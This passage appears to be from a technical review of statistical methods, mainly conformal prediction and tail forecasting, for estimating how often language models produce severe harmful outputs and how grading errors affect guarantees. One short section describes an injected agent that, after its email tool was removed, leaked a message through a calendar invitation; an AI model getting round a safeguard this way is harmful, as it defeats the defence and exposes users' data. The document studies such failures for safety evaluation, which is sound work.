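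Pasche and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with heavy-tailed or normal noise, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and coverage targets from 99.9% to 99.999%. In most of these settings the ordinary intervals were infinite. Using the estimated quantile directly often gave too little coverage when the calibration set was small. The most cautious type of confidence interval, based on the profile likelihood, met the target on average in all but one setting. It fell slightly short at the 99.999% target with predictions from a neural network. With normal noise, the intervals were wider than necessary. The calculation also failed numerically in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 cases and the highest target, but never with 10,000. When it fails, Pasche and colleagues recommend computing the confidence interval by resampling the data.

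They then forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the following ten years and tested them on the next 38, giving more weight to calibration days from the same season. At the 99.99% target, the ordinary intervals were infinite, while the extrapolated ones were finite and met the target for every model. This is weak evidence, because only 1.4 of the test days should exceed a 99.99% interval. Even if the true miss rate were twice the target, there would be nearly a one in four chance of seeing at most one such day, assuming days were independent. The evidence is stronger at lower targets, where more misses are expected. Pasche and colleagues left out the years after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed substantially. A tail fitted to the old data might not have described the new floods.

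### Bounded scales and open-ended losses

Extrapolation is of little use on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the developer in the running example wants 99% coverage of severe outputs. Ten of the 50 severe scores exceed 3, and the fitted scale parameter is 2. A shape parameter of −0.5 gives a threshold of 6.1, and one of −0.2 gives 7.5. With ten scores, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.25 when its value is −0.2, so the data can hardly distinguish the two.

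The difference matters because the severe range starts at 7. With a threshold of 6.1, the developer flags outputs that the judge grades 0.9 or higher. With a threshold of 7.5, it flags everything, as it would with an infinite threshold. The upper end of a confidence interval would very probably be above 7 as well.

A shape of −0.2 also implies that scores could reach 13, although no two grades on the scale are more than 10 apart. The panel cannot give a grade above 10, so it would give the same grade to two outputs beyond the rubric's top description even if one were a thousand times worse than the other. Extrapolating the grades cannot recover that difference. Extrapolation is better suited to open-ended measures such as money lost, hours of disruption or the number of people whose records leaked.

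### Forecasting the riskiest queries in a deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest deployment queries will be.

One approach starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows a particular behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. This probability is continuous, whereas a single answer either shows the behaviour or does not, so it can reveal how close a model came to complying even in a test where it refused every request.

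Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.
- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. For elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

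To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ follows a straight line, aψ + b. Setting that share to 1/n gives the forecast

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The method estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. A straight line here means an exponential tail, so the method amounts to fitting a generalized Pareto tail, with its shape parameter fixed at zero, to ψ instead of a nonconformity score.

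On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.001 for one query in 100 and 0.01 for one in 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is two thirds. The next two values are 1.33 and 0.89, which give forecasts of 0.046 for one query in 10,000 and 0.13 for one in 100,000.

These forecasts can indicate that some query among 100,000 will probably have a 13% chance of producing dangerous instructions, but they do not identify that query or provide an interval for how severe the panel would judge any single output to be.

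### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous biological and chemical substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries for each. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would answer with one fixed harmful sentence, or with its key word, because this takes a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of up to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 for aggregate risk. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

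| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

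The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure because a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less. The method alters a model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered model. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

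Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the measured risk depends heavily on the choice of test queries. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised that probability from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. They forecast the risk on unseen rewordings accurately, but they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same query would usually have appeared in both the training and test sets.

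In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 uses a particular trick to get around refusals, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million contains about 100.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, distinguish this error from two others. Noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, and curvature in the tail can push it either way. A rare kind of query missing from the test makes the forecast too low, and fitting the line better cannot correct this if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven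 models they tested. They propose instead fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. On new sets of toxic prompts, fine-tuning reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

### Counting or simulating instead of extrapolating

Developers can measure more common behaviours directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their estimates for three GPT-5-series models were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Counting works for the running example, where 0.5% of outputs are severe, but not for a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million replies.

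Researchers can also reach a rare behaviour in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages reach events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. They use this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are artificial strings of text pieces, and they warn that the probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

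### How many answers before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, study how long a model can keep answering the same prompt safely. For a prompt X, let T be the position of the first unsafe answer when the model answers repeatedly. They seek a lower bound L(X) with

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

If each answer is unsafe with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 attempts on average, and the best 90% lower bound on the number of attempts is about 105. The method also allows answers to depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps revising a request.

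T is often too large to observe. If a developer stops after C safe answers, they know only that T is larger than C. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and the same problem arises when a medical study ends before some patients have died. Leaving out the censored prompts would make unsafe answers appear to come sooner than they do.

Davidov and colleagues start with a regression model that predicts a range of possible lower bounds on T for each prompt X. For each level τ between 0 and 1, T should fall below the predicted bound q_τ(X) with probability τ. They then calibrate these predictions.

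1. Before generating any answers, set a limit C for each calibration prompt. It may depend on the prompt, but not on the answers.
2. Generate answers until one is unsafe or the limit is reached.
3. For each τ, keep the prompts with C ≥ q_τ(X). For these, the developer knows whether an unsafe answer came before the candidate bound.
4. Weight each of these prompts by 1 divided by the probability that its limit would be high enough. Add up the weights of those with T < q_τ(X), and divide by the number of all calibration prompts. This estimates the miss rate.
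5. Choose the largest τ for which the estimated miss rate, there and at every smaller τ, is at most α.

The weights correct for the prompts that the developer did not test far enough. If the developer tests only one in ten prompts of some kind, each tested prompt counts as ten. In many medical studies, researchers have to estimate the corresponding probabilities, but here the developer sets the probability of testing each prompt and so knows it exactly.

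Large weights make the estimated miss rate noisy, so Davidov and colleagues choose the limits to keep the average weight small. Each prompt gets either no answers or enough to check a fairly high candidate bound f. With a total budget of B answers, they choose the probabilities π of testing each prompt to minimise the sum of 1/π while keeping the sum of f × π within B. Setting the derivatives to zero gives π proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt that needs 100 times as many answers should be tested a tenth as often.

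For example, suppose 50 prompts need 10 answers each, another 50 need 1,000 each, and the budget is 5,500 answers. The best plan is to test all the 10-answer prompts and a tenth of the 1,000-answer prompts, giving them weights of 1 and 10. Allotting each prompt 55 answers on average would test only 5.5% of the 1,000-answer prompts, giving them a weight of about 18, and would leave part of the budget unused because the other prompts need only 10 answers each.

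### The guarantee and the toxicity experiment

The resulting bound has a finite-sample guarantee for independent prompts from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ)/m),

where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is an upper limit on the weights. The last term is the slack, which allows coverage to be below the target. With 20,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, it is about 3 percentage points if every weight is 1, but 18 points if weights can reach 10. A 90% target would then guarantee only 72% coverage. To limit γ, Davidov and colleagues cap the candidate bounds, so the method cannot certify arbitrarily long runs of safe answers.

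Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, completed the first halves of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences, each split in half. A classifier then labelled the completions as toxic or not. The experiment used about 30 million completions, with 20% of the prompts for calibration and a 90% coverage target. Over five runs, the optimised method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested, much closer than the slack term alone would guarantee. The regression model's uncalibrated bounds were too cautious. A simpler scheme that set limits without regard to the prompt gave too little coverage at small budgets and varied widely between runs. The coverage results apply to the classifier's labels, which human graders might disagree with.

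### What stratum coverage would require

The methods differ in what they predict and in how much their guarantees depend on the tail.

| Method | Prediction | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conformal prediction | An interval for one output | Independent outputs, generalized Pareto tail | Marginal coverage, asymptotic |
| Forecasts from elicitation probabilities | The risk from n queries | Unchanged query distribution, straight-line tail | None for a finite test |
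| Bounds on time to an unsafe answer | A lower bound for one prompt | Independent prompts, limits set before sampling | Marginal coverage with slack, finite-sample |

As published, none of them provides stratum coverage. Extreme conformal prediction could if the developer fitted the tail to severe outputs alone, because the argument with two error levels also works within a stratum. But to have 50 scores in the top 5%, as in the example with purchases, the developer would need 1,000 severe outputs, which in the running example means grading about 200,000 outputs. With that many severe outputs, ordinary stratum calibration could already reach 99.9% coverage without any assumption about the tail.

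Developers can combine forecasts of rare behaviours with stratum coverage to estimate how many severe outputs will go unflagged. If a developer expects 5,000 severe outputs in a deployment of a million outputs, 90% coverage of the severe stratum leaves about 500 unflagged on average, and the forecast cannot help find them.

Davidov and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not hold within subgroups, including the prompts that receive especially high or low bounds. Suppose 2% of prompts usually produce an unsafe answer within 20 attempts. As with rare severe outputs, a 90% target allows the bound to be too high for every one of them. With 20 answers per prompt, a developer could identify the prompts whose first unsafe answer comes within 20 attempts and calibrate on them separately. This would protect the prompts that fail quickly, but it would also lower the bounds for safer prompts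 to 20 or less if the regression model cannot distinguish the two groups.

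## Errors in the severity grades

Coverage guarantees apply to the recorded grade, because the calibration set contains no other measure of harm. An interval that contains the recorded grade counts as a success even if that grade is wrong.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* describes a test in which a defence had removed the email tool from an AI agent. An attacker's planted instructions told the agent to send a message to an outside address. The agent instead sent the message through a calendar invitation to that address. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded the attack as failed. Prediction intervals calibrated on such records could cover every recorded outcome and still miss the true severity of this leak.

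### Three ways of grading severity

Human graders often rate severity on a five-point scale. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had 17 people rate 2,904 answers to adversarial prompts from 1 (no harm) to 5 (severe and possibly irreversible harm), with about 16 ratings per answer. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.80. Agreement differed between the four models that wrote the answers. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, also found that agreement differed between models, and its graders' ratings tended to be further apart for Mistral's models.

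High overall agreement can hide disagreement about which outputs are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 answers as harmful or safe. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so they disagreed about at least 58 of the first person's 161, or 36%. An automated judge marked 163 as harmful, and its labels matched the first person's more closely than the second person's did.

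Graders may disagree less about flagrant cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people graded the harmfulness of prompts on a four-point scale and agreed most at the two ends. Both graders chose the most harmful level in 23.9% of 945 pairs of ratings and the safest in 15.6%, though these shares also depend on how many prompts lay at each end. When the four levels were merged into two, Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two graders for chance, was 0.55. The prompts were deliberately borderline, so graders would probably agree more on ordinary ones.

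Some evaluations record an automated judge's grade as the outcome. *MHSafeEval* compared its judge with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues, counting a grade of 2 or more out of 5 as harmful. The judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33. The published figures imply that this expert considered 9 of 91 dialogues harmless and that the judge counted 5 of those 9 as harmful. They also imply that the judge counted as harmful 14 of the 23 dialogues that the other expert considered harmless. The experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge distinguishes a 3 from a 5.

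*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* grades the worst action that an attack caused an agent to take. A program assigns the level from a log of the agent's actions, based on whether the action was reversible, whether it affected anyone besides the user, and whether it expanded someone's privileges. Three language models then graded 188 episodes from a plain description of the same actions.

| Level | Worst result of the attack | Episodes |
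|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | 94 |
| 1 | A safeguard blocked the action | 0 |
| 2 | Reversible action affecting only the user | 0 |
| 3 | Irreversible action affecting only the user | 11 |
| 4 | Effect on another person, an outside address or shared data | 79 |
| 5 | Expanded privileges, such as lasting access to a file | 1 |
| 6 | Several harmful actions of increasing severity | 3 |

The judges matched the program's level in 86 to 97% of episodes, and alpha among them was 0.91. But all three judges graded every level-6 episode as level 4. Three mistakes in 188 episodes hardly affect alpha, yet a calibration set graded by these judges would have no cases labeled level 6. The program's grades are also only a rough measure of harm, since sending an outsider a trivial note and sending them a payroll file both count as level 4.

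### Intervals around a judge's rating

When the judge writes its rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. Sheng and colleagues built their intervals from the probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5, rather than from the judge's rating alone. Seven of their nine conformal methods predict the human rating from the logarithms of these five probabilities. The other two treat the ratings as ordered categories and use the probabilities directly. For summaries, the target was the average of three human ratings.

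The table shows results for four of the methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 90% coverage target, after the interval endpoints were adjusted to possible ratings. Each cell gives the average interval width (at most 4) and the coverage.

| Method | Fluency of summaries | Solutions to maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 1.44; 94% | 3.53; 96% |
| Errors weighted by similarity (LVD) | 1.12; 93% | 3.09; 93% |
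| Neural network over rating ranges (R2CCP) | 0.91; 91% | 2.09; 87% |
| Ordinal prediction sets | 1.78; 14% | 0.58; 74% |

Sheng and colleagues consider R2CCP the best compromise between coverage and width. A correctly implemented conformal method should not have 14% coverage on randomly split data, so the row with that result is weak evidence about ordinal methods in general.

The intervals also correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. GPT-4o mini's fluency ratings were off by 2.0 points on average, while the midpoints of the R2CCP intervals were off by only 0.5. But correcting the judge does not remove disagreement among the human raters. For the relevance of summaries, an interval around one randomly chosen rater's grade had to be 2.0 points wide to contain the three raters' average grade at the target rate. The R2CCP intervals were about equally wide with each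 of the three judges.

The correction may not carry over to other data. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on news summaries and tested on dialogue summaries, coverage for consistency fell to about 31% with every judge, although the scale was the same.

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods on a judge that rates answers about images. Three reached nearly 100% coverage, but only with intervals almost as wide as the whole five-point scale. A histogram-based method gave intervals 2.97 points wide with 88.0% coverage.

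There is only weak evidence that combining judges could make the intervals more stable. Liu used the same datasets and three judges as Sheng and colleagues, with 40% of the data for calibrating each judge, 10% for recalibrating the combined interval and 50% for testing. The combined results are almost exactly the average of the three judges' separate results. With the histogram-based method, for example, the judges' intervals had coverage of 73%, 77% and 73% on one set of reasoning problems, and the combined interval had 74%. Recalibration on randomly split data should have brought the combined coverage close to 90%, so the published figures probably do not show how well Liu's procedure can perform.

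Sheng et al. and Liu report coverage for each dataset and each aspect of quality, but not for each rating level, so poor coverage of the lowest ratings would not show up in their results. The ratings also measure quality, not harm, so these experiments do not show how well the methods would cover severe outputs.

### When harmless outputs enter the severe stratum

Even rare grading errors can distort a rare stratum. Suppose the panel in the running example grades all 50 severe outputs correctly but also grades 1% of the 9,950 others as severe. The recorded severe stratum then contains about 150 outputs, and about two thirds of them are not severe. A 90% guarantee for this stratum allows the intervals to miss 15 of the 150 outputs. If all 15 are truly severe, the intervals miss 30% of the 50 severe outputs.

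By the dilution bound, if a share c of the recorded stratum does not belong there, the miss rate among the outputs that do belong can be as high as α/(1 − c).

The judge's grades for the mistaken outputs determine how close the miss rate comes to this limit. If these outputs are violent scenes from novels that both the judge and the panel take for real threats, the two grades are close, and the outputs add about 100 small nonconformity scores to the stratum. The threshold then moves to rank 136 of 150, leaving 14 scores above it instead of 4. All 14 could belong to severe outputs that the judge took for harmless.

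Suppose instead that graders entered the wrong number for 100 ordinary replies. For example, the judge gives a soup recipe 0.5 and the panel's recorded grade is 8, so the nonconformity score is 7.5. With 100 scores of about this size in a stratum of 150, the threshold rises above 7, and people have to read every output.

To keep the share of non-severe outputs in the severe stratum below 10%, the panel can wrongly grade at most about 1 in 1,800 non-severe outputs as severe. A typical agreement study is too small to confirm an error rate this low. Confirming it with 95% confidence would require the panel to grade about 5,400 non-severe outputs without marking any as severe.

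The developer can remove most of these errors by having other graders check the 150 outputs recorded as severe. If the second graders also make mistakes on 1% of non-severe outputs, independently of the first, only about one of the 100 mistaken outputs will still be graded severe. The guarantee then applies to grades produced by this two-step procedure, so anyone checking coverage later has to use the same procedure.

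The second check cannot find severe outputs that the panel graded as harmless. Suppose the panel misses 10 of the 50 severe outputs, and the judge also rates those 10 as harmless. Intervals that cover 90% of the 40 recorded severe outputs then reach the severe range for only 36 of the 50, or 72%. Finding the 10 missed outputs requires regrading outputs recorded as non-severe, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain only about one missed output.

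### Widening the interval to allow for errors

Rafe and Das faced the same problem with the injury levels that Texas police recorded. In Wisconsin, researchers had linked police reports to medical records for 120,534 crash victims, and the police level matched the medical one for only 51% of them. Most mismatches were between neighbouring levels.

Their solution first declares a band around each recorded level. Suppose the true level falls outside this band with probability δ. If an interval covers the recorded level with probability at least 1 − α, widening it by the band gives an interval that covers the true level with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

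The widened interval can miss the true level only if the original interval missed the recorded level or the true level lies outside the band. The first has probability at most α and the second at most δ, so the widened interval misses the true level with probability at most α + δ. Rafe and Das also prove that no better bound holds for every distribution.

For example, suppose an interval runs from 2 to 5 and the band extends one grade in each direction. The widened interval runs from 1 to 6, and with δ = 0.02, a 90% guarantee for the recorded grade becomes an 88% guarantee for the true one. Without a band, we have to subtract the overall error rate instead, so if 49% of recorded grades are wrong, the guarantee falls to 41%.

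The band can also be wider in one direction. Under-recording is the more dangerous error, and Rafe and Das calculate from the Wisconsin figures that extending the band one level upward leaves only about 0.6% of drivers with an injury above it. But the scale is short and the intervals for motorcyclists were already wide, so adding a level at each end usually makes them cover nearly the entire scale.

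The band is an assumption because the Texas records contain no medical assessments to test it against. The Wisconsin figures come from 2008 to 2012 and over-represent people who received medical care. Reporting errors also vary between police agencies. Rafe and Das therefore treat the band and δ as inputs that users should vary to see how much the results change.

Developers can check a band by asking a more careful panel to regrade a sample, but the sample has to include enough severe outputs. In the agent study, the judges graded every level-6 episode two levels too low, so a band of one level would have failed for all of them if the judges' grades had been the recorded ones.

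A low average δ, like high average coverage, does not guarantee the same in a rare stratum. With δ = 0.02, the true grades of all 50 severe outputs could lie outside the band. The result holds among truly severe outputs only if δ is small among them and the original intervals cover their recorded grades at the nominal rate. Stratum calibration does not ensure this, because it groups outputs by their recorded grades.

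### When graders disagree without being wrong

The band result assumes that each output has a true grade. This is reasonable when graders disagree about whether an agent's deletion can be undone, because someone can check. For other harms, graders may still disagree even after grading more carefully.

In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four graders with experience of disability rated 175 prompts. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.63 for harmfulness but only 0.43 to 0.56 for three measures of severity: urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person. The graders' median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Each gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience. This suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences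 in judgment rather than carelessness.

Two of the graders also labelled each of 525 model answers as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 143. They agreed least about answers that expressed pity or glorified disabled people, and most about physical harm and stereotyping. A fifth person settled the disputes and labelled 57 of the 143 answers harmful. Those 57 made up nearly half of the 124 answers that were finally counted as harmful, so someone else settling the disputes might have produced a very different harmful stratum.

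When graders genuinely disagree, the developer has to decide whose grade the interval should predict. Suppose five graders give an output 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8. The average is 4.4, which puts the output in the serious stratum even though no grader considered it serious. The median is 2, which makes it minor. A narrow interval around either number would hide that two of the five graders considered the output severe.

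An alternative is to record one randomly chosen grader's grade for each calibration output. The interval then covers, with the stated probability, the grade that another randomly chosen grader would give a new output. It tends to be wider than an interval for the average grade because it allows for differences between graders.

The second-highest of five grades may be a better target for deciding what people should review. It is 8 in this example, so an output can enter the severe stratum if two graders are concerned, but a single careless grader can't put it there. Conformal prediction works with any rule for combining grades, provided the developer applies it the same way to calibration and new outputs. The number of graders must also stay the same, because the second-highest of 16 grades tends to be higher than the second-highest of five.

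This rule also reduces contamination. If each grader independently mistakes 1% of non-severe outputs for severe, at least two of five make the same mistake on about 0.1%. The recorded stratum then has 10 non-severe outputs instead of 100, in addition to the 50 severe ones, and a 90% guarantee for that stratum allows the intervals to miss at most 12% of the truly severe outputs.

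## Exchangeability within a severity stratum

The proof of stratum coverage assumed that all the calibration outputs and the new output are exchangeable, which is more than it needs. The method tests a candidate grade of 8 only against the scores of severe calibration outputs. For a stratum S, the exact condition is therefore:

If we condition on the new output being in S and on which calibration outputs are in S, then the nonconformity scores of those calibration outputs and the new output have the same joint distribution in any order.

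This condition does not involve the other strata or how common S is. For example, a developer could take the minor calibration outputs from January and the severe ones from June. New severe outputs would still have at least 90% coverage on average, as long as they resembled June's.

### When only the mix of strata changes

Severe outputs can become more common without changing in kind, for instance when more users make the same dangerous requests as before. In this case, called label shift, the share of each stratum changes, but the outputs within each stratum keep the same distribution.

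Label shift can break marginal coverage. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three overlapping classes that made up 10%, 60% and 30% of the calibration data but 30%, 20% and 50% of the test data. Standard conformal sets fell short of their target coverage, even though the classifier was optimal for the calibration data.

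In one set of invented counts from the running example, the pooled threshold missed 7.6% of minor outputs, 52% of serious ones and 90% of severe ones, or 10% of all outputs. If severe outputs become ten times as common and replace minor ones, 10,000 outputs contain 9,050 minor, 450 serious and 500 severe. The intervals then miss about 1,371 of them, and marginal coverage falls to 86%.

Setting a separate threshold for each stratum keeps coverage at 90% or more in every stratum, and therefore in any mix of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this requires no knowledge of the new mix. Their other method reweights the pooled scores to match the new mix, but it guarantees only marginal coverage and needs weights that developers usually have to estimate. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, Si, Park and colleagues (2023) account for the errors in these estimates when constructing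 the prediction sets.

Developers can also change the mix on purpose. Suppose the panel grades random outputs until it has found 500 severe ones, and the developer then keeps a random 9,500 of the minor outputs and 450 of the serious ones. The severe threshold is now the score at rank 451 of 500. Average coverage of severe outputs is still 90%, and its standard deviation across calibration sets falls from 4.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

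The pooled threshold, however, rises until only 1,044 of the 10,450 scores lie above it. If 420 of those belong to severe outputs, the other 624 belong to minor and serious ones. Among 10,000 outputs with the usual mix, the pooled intervals would miss about 624 minor and serious outputs and 42 severe ones, or 666 in total, so marginal coverage would be 93% instead of 90%.

Finding 500 severe outputs this way requires grading about 100,000. Sending the panel only the outputs that the judge flags as suspicious reduces the grading, but it changes which severe outputs enter the calibration set.

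### How selection changes a stratum

Let r(x, y) be the recording probability, the chance that an output with features x and grade y ends up in the calibration data. Let r_S be its average over all outputs in stratum S. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of recorded outputs within the stratum is

P(x, y | S, recorded) = P(x, y | S) × r(x, y) / r_S.

The recorded distribution within a stratum is the true distribution with each kind of output weighted by r, its probability of being recorded. The two distributions agree if r is constant within the stratum. Discarding surplus minor outputs at random meets this condition because it changes r between strata but not within them.

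Coverage requires less, because the threshold depends only on the scores. Adding up all the outputs in S that have the same score s gives

P(s | S, recorded) = P(s | S) × r_S(s) / r_S,

where r_S(s) is the average recording probability of outputs in S with that score. If this average is the same for every score, the recorded scores have the right distribution even if the recorded outputs do not. For example, a developer might record 10% of chat replies but only 2% of agent actions. Chat replies would then be over-represented among the recorded severe outputs. This would not affect the severe threshold if the judge's errors on severe outputs had the same distribution for both.

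Sending the panel only suspicious outputs fails this test. If the panel sees only outputs the judge grades 2 or higher, a severe output that the judge grades 0.5 has zero probability of being recorded. The calibration set therefore omits some of the largest scores.

### Easy cases recorded more often

Less extreme selection can also reduce coverage. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 severe outputs, and those that the judge grades accurately are more likely to enter the calibration data, perhaps because users recognise and report obvious harm more often.

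| Nonconformity score | Severe outputs | Recording probability | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 4 to 5 | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Above 5 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

For a 90% target, the threshold is the 55th smallest of the 60 recorded scores, which is about 4. But only 800 of the 1,000 severe outputs score 4 or lower, so true coverage is about 80%. The correct threshold is 5, so the developer should have flagged outputs that the judge grades 2 or higher, instead of only those graded 3 or higher.

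Testing on other recorded outputs would not reveal the problem, because 55 of every 60 have scores of 4 or lower and measured coverage would be about 92%.

The size of the error depends on how the recording probability varies with misses:

true miss rate = recorded miss rate − Cov(r, miss) / r_S,

where the covariance is taken over all outputs in the stratum and "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Here the covariance is −0.007 and r_S is 0.06, so the true miss rate is 8.3% + 11.7% = 20%. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives the same correction for predictions made over time when some outcomes stay hidden. If hard cases are revealed less often than easy ones, the true miss rate is higher than the revealed cases suggest. If hard cases are revealed more often, it is lower.

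If the developer knows each output's probability r of being recorded, and r is never zero, weighting each recorded output by 1/r restores the guarantee. In the example, the single recorded output with a score above 5 would count as 100 outputs, so the corrected threshold would be very noisy. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, or use bounds if they know too little about the selection to do so.

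### Many outputs from one source

Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, often produce dozens of severe outputs with the same attack method. Suppose the 50 severe calibration outputs come from five methods, ten from each, and the judge makes nearly the same error on all ten outputs from a method.

The calibration set then effectively contains five scores. The threshold at rank 46 of 50 falls among the ten outputs with the largest error. If a new attack method is exchangeable with the other five, it has the largest error of all six with probability 1/6. Coverage for outputs from a new method is therefore about 83%, not 90%, and no other threshold among the 50 scores would noticeably raise it.

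*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains that the standard proof fails because an output from a new source is not exchangeable with a data set that contains several outputs from the same source. Hierarchical exchangeability may still hold. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) defines this to mean that the groups are exchangeable with each other and the observations within each group are also exchangeable.

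The simplest solution in the review *Conformal Prediction* (2024) is to draw one case at random from each group and calibrate on those. With five methods as the groups, the 90% threshold is infinite, and the developer needs at least nine methods for a finite one. The guarantee also weights each method equally, however many outputs it produces. The review describes two other approaches that use all the data. One is valid only asymptotically, and the other has a finite-sample guarantee but tends to give wider intervals than necessary.

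Having several outputs from the same source doesn't break exchangeability if the new output comes from the same pool. If the developer shuffles all the severe outputs from the five methods and holds one out, the outputs are exchangeable and the coverage guarantee holds. The guarantee then applies to further outputs from those five methods, but not to outputs from a sixth method.

*On the Validity of Conformal Prediction for Network Data Under Non-Uniform Sampling* (Lunde, 2023) proves a similar result for surveys in which participants recruit people they know. Such samples can be very unrepresentative, but coverage still holds for a person drawn at random from the sample, provided relabelling the people in it would not change who was selected. For a random walk through a network, Lunde also proves coverage for people outside the sample, but this result requires weights and holds only asymptotically.

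### Outputs that trained the judge

Severe outputs are scarce, so developers are tempted to use the same ones to train the judge and to calibrate the intervals. Suppose 20 of the 50 severe calibration outputs were also training examples, and the judge grades those 20 so accurately that their scores are the 20 smallest. The threshold at rank 46 is then the 26th smallest score among the other 30. A new severe output is exchangeable only with those 30, so its coverage is 26/31, or 84%.

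The guarantee fails because the judge treats the training examples differently from new outputs. Leaving out the 20 training examples restores the guarantee. The threshold is then the 28th smallest of the remaining 30 scores, and coverage is 28/31, or just over 90%. Near-copies of training examples should also be left out, since the judge may have learned their grades as well.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which uses every case for both training and calibration. It keeps its guarantee by retraining the predictor with the new case included, once for each candidate grade. A language-model judge would have to be trained eleven times per output.

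### Strata redrawn after seeing the scores

Moving a cut after looking at the calibration scores can lower coverage. Exchangeability then fails even if all the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, because the calibration outputs influenced the cut and the new output did not.

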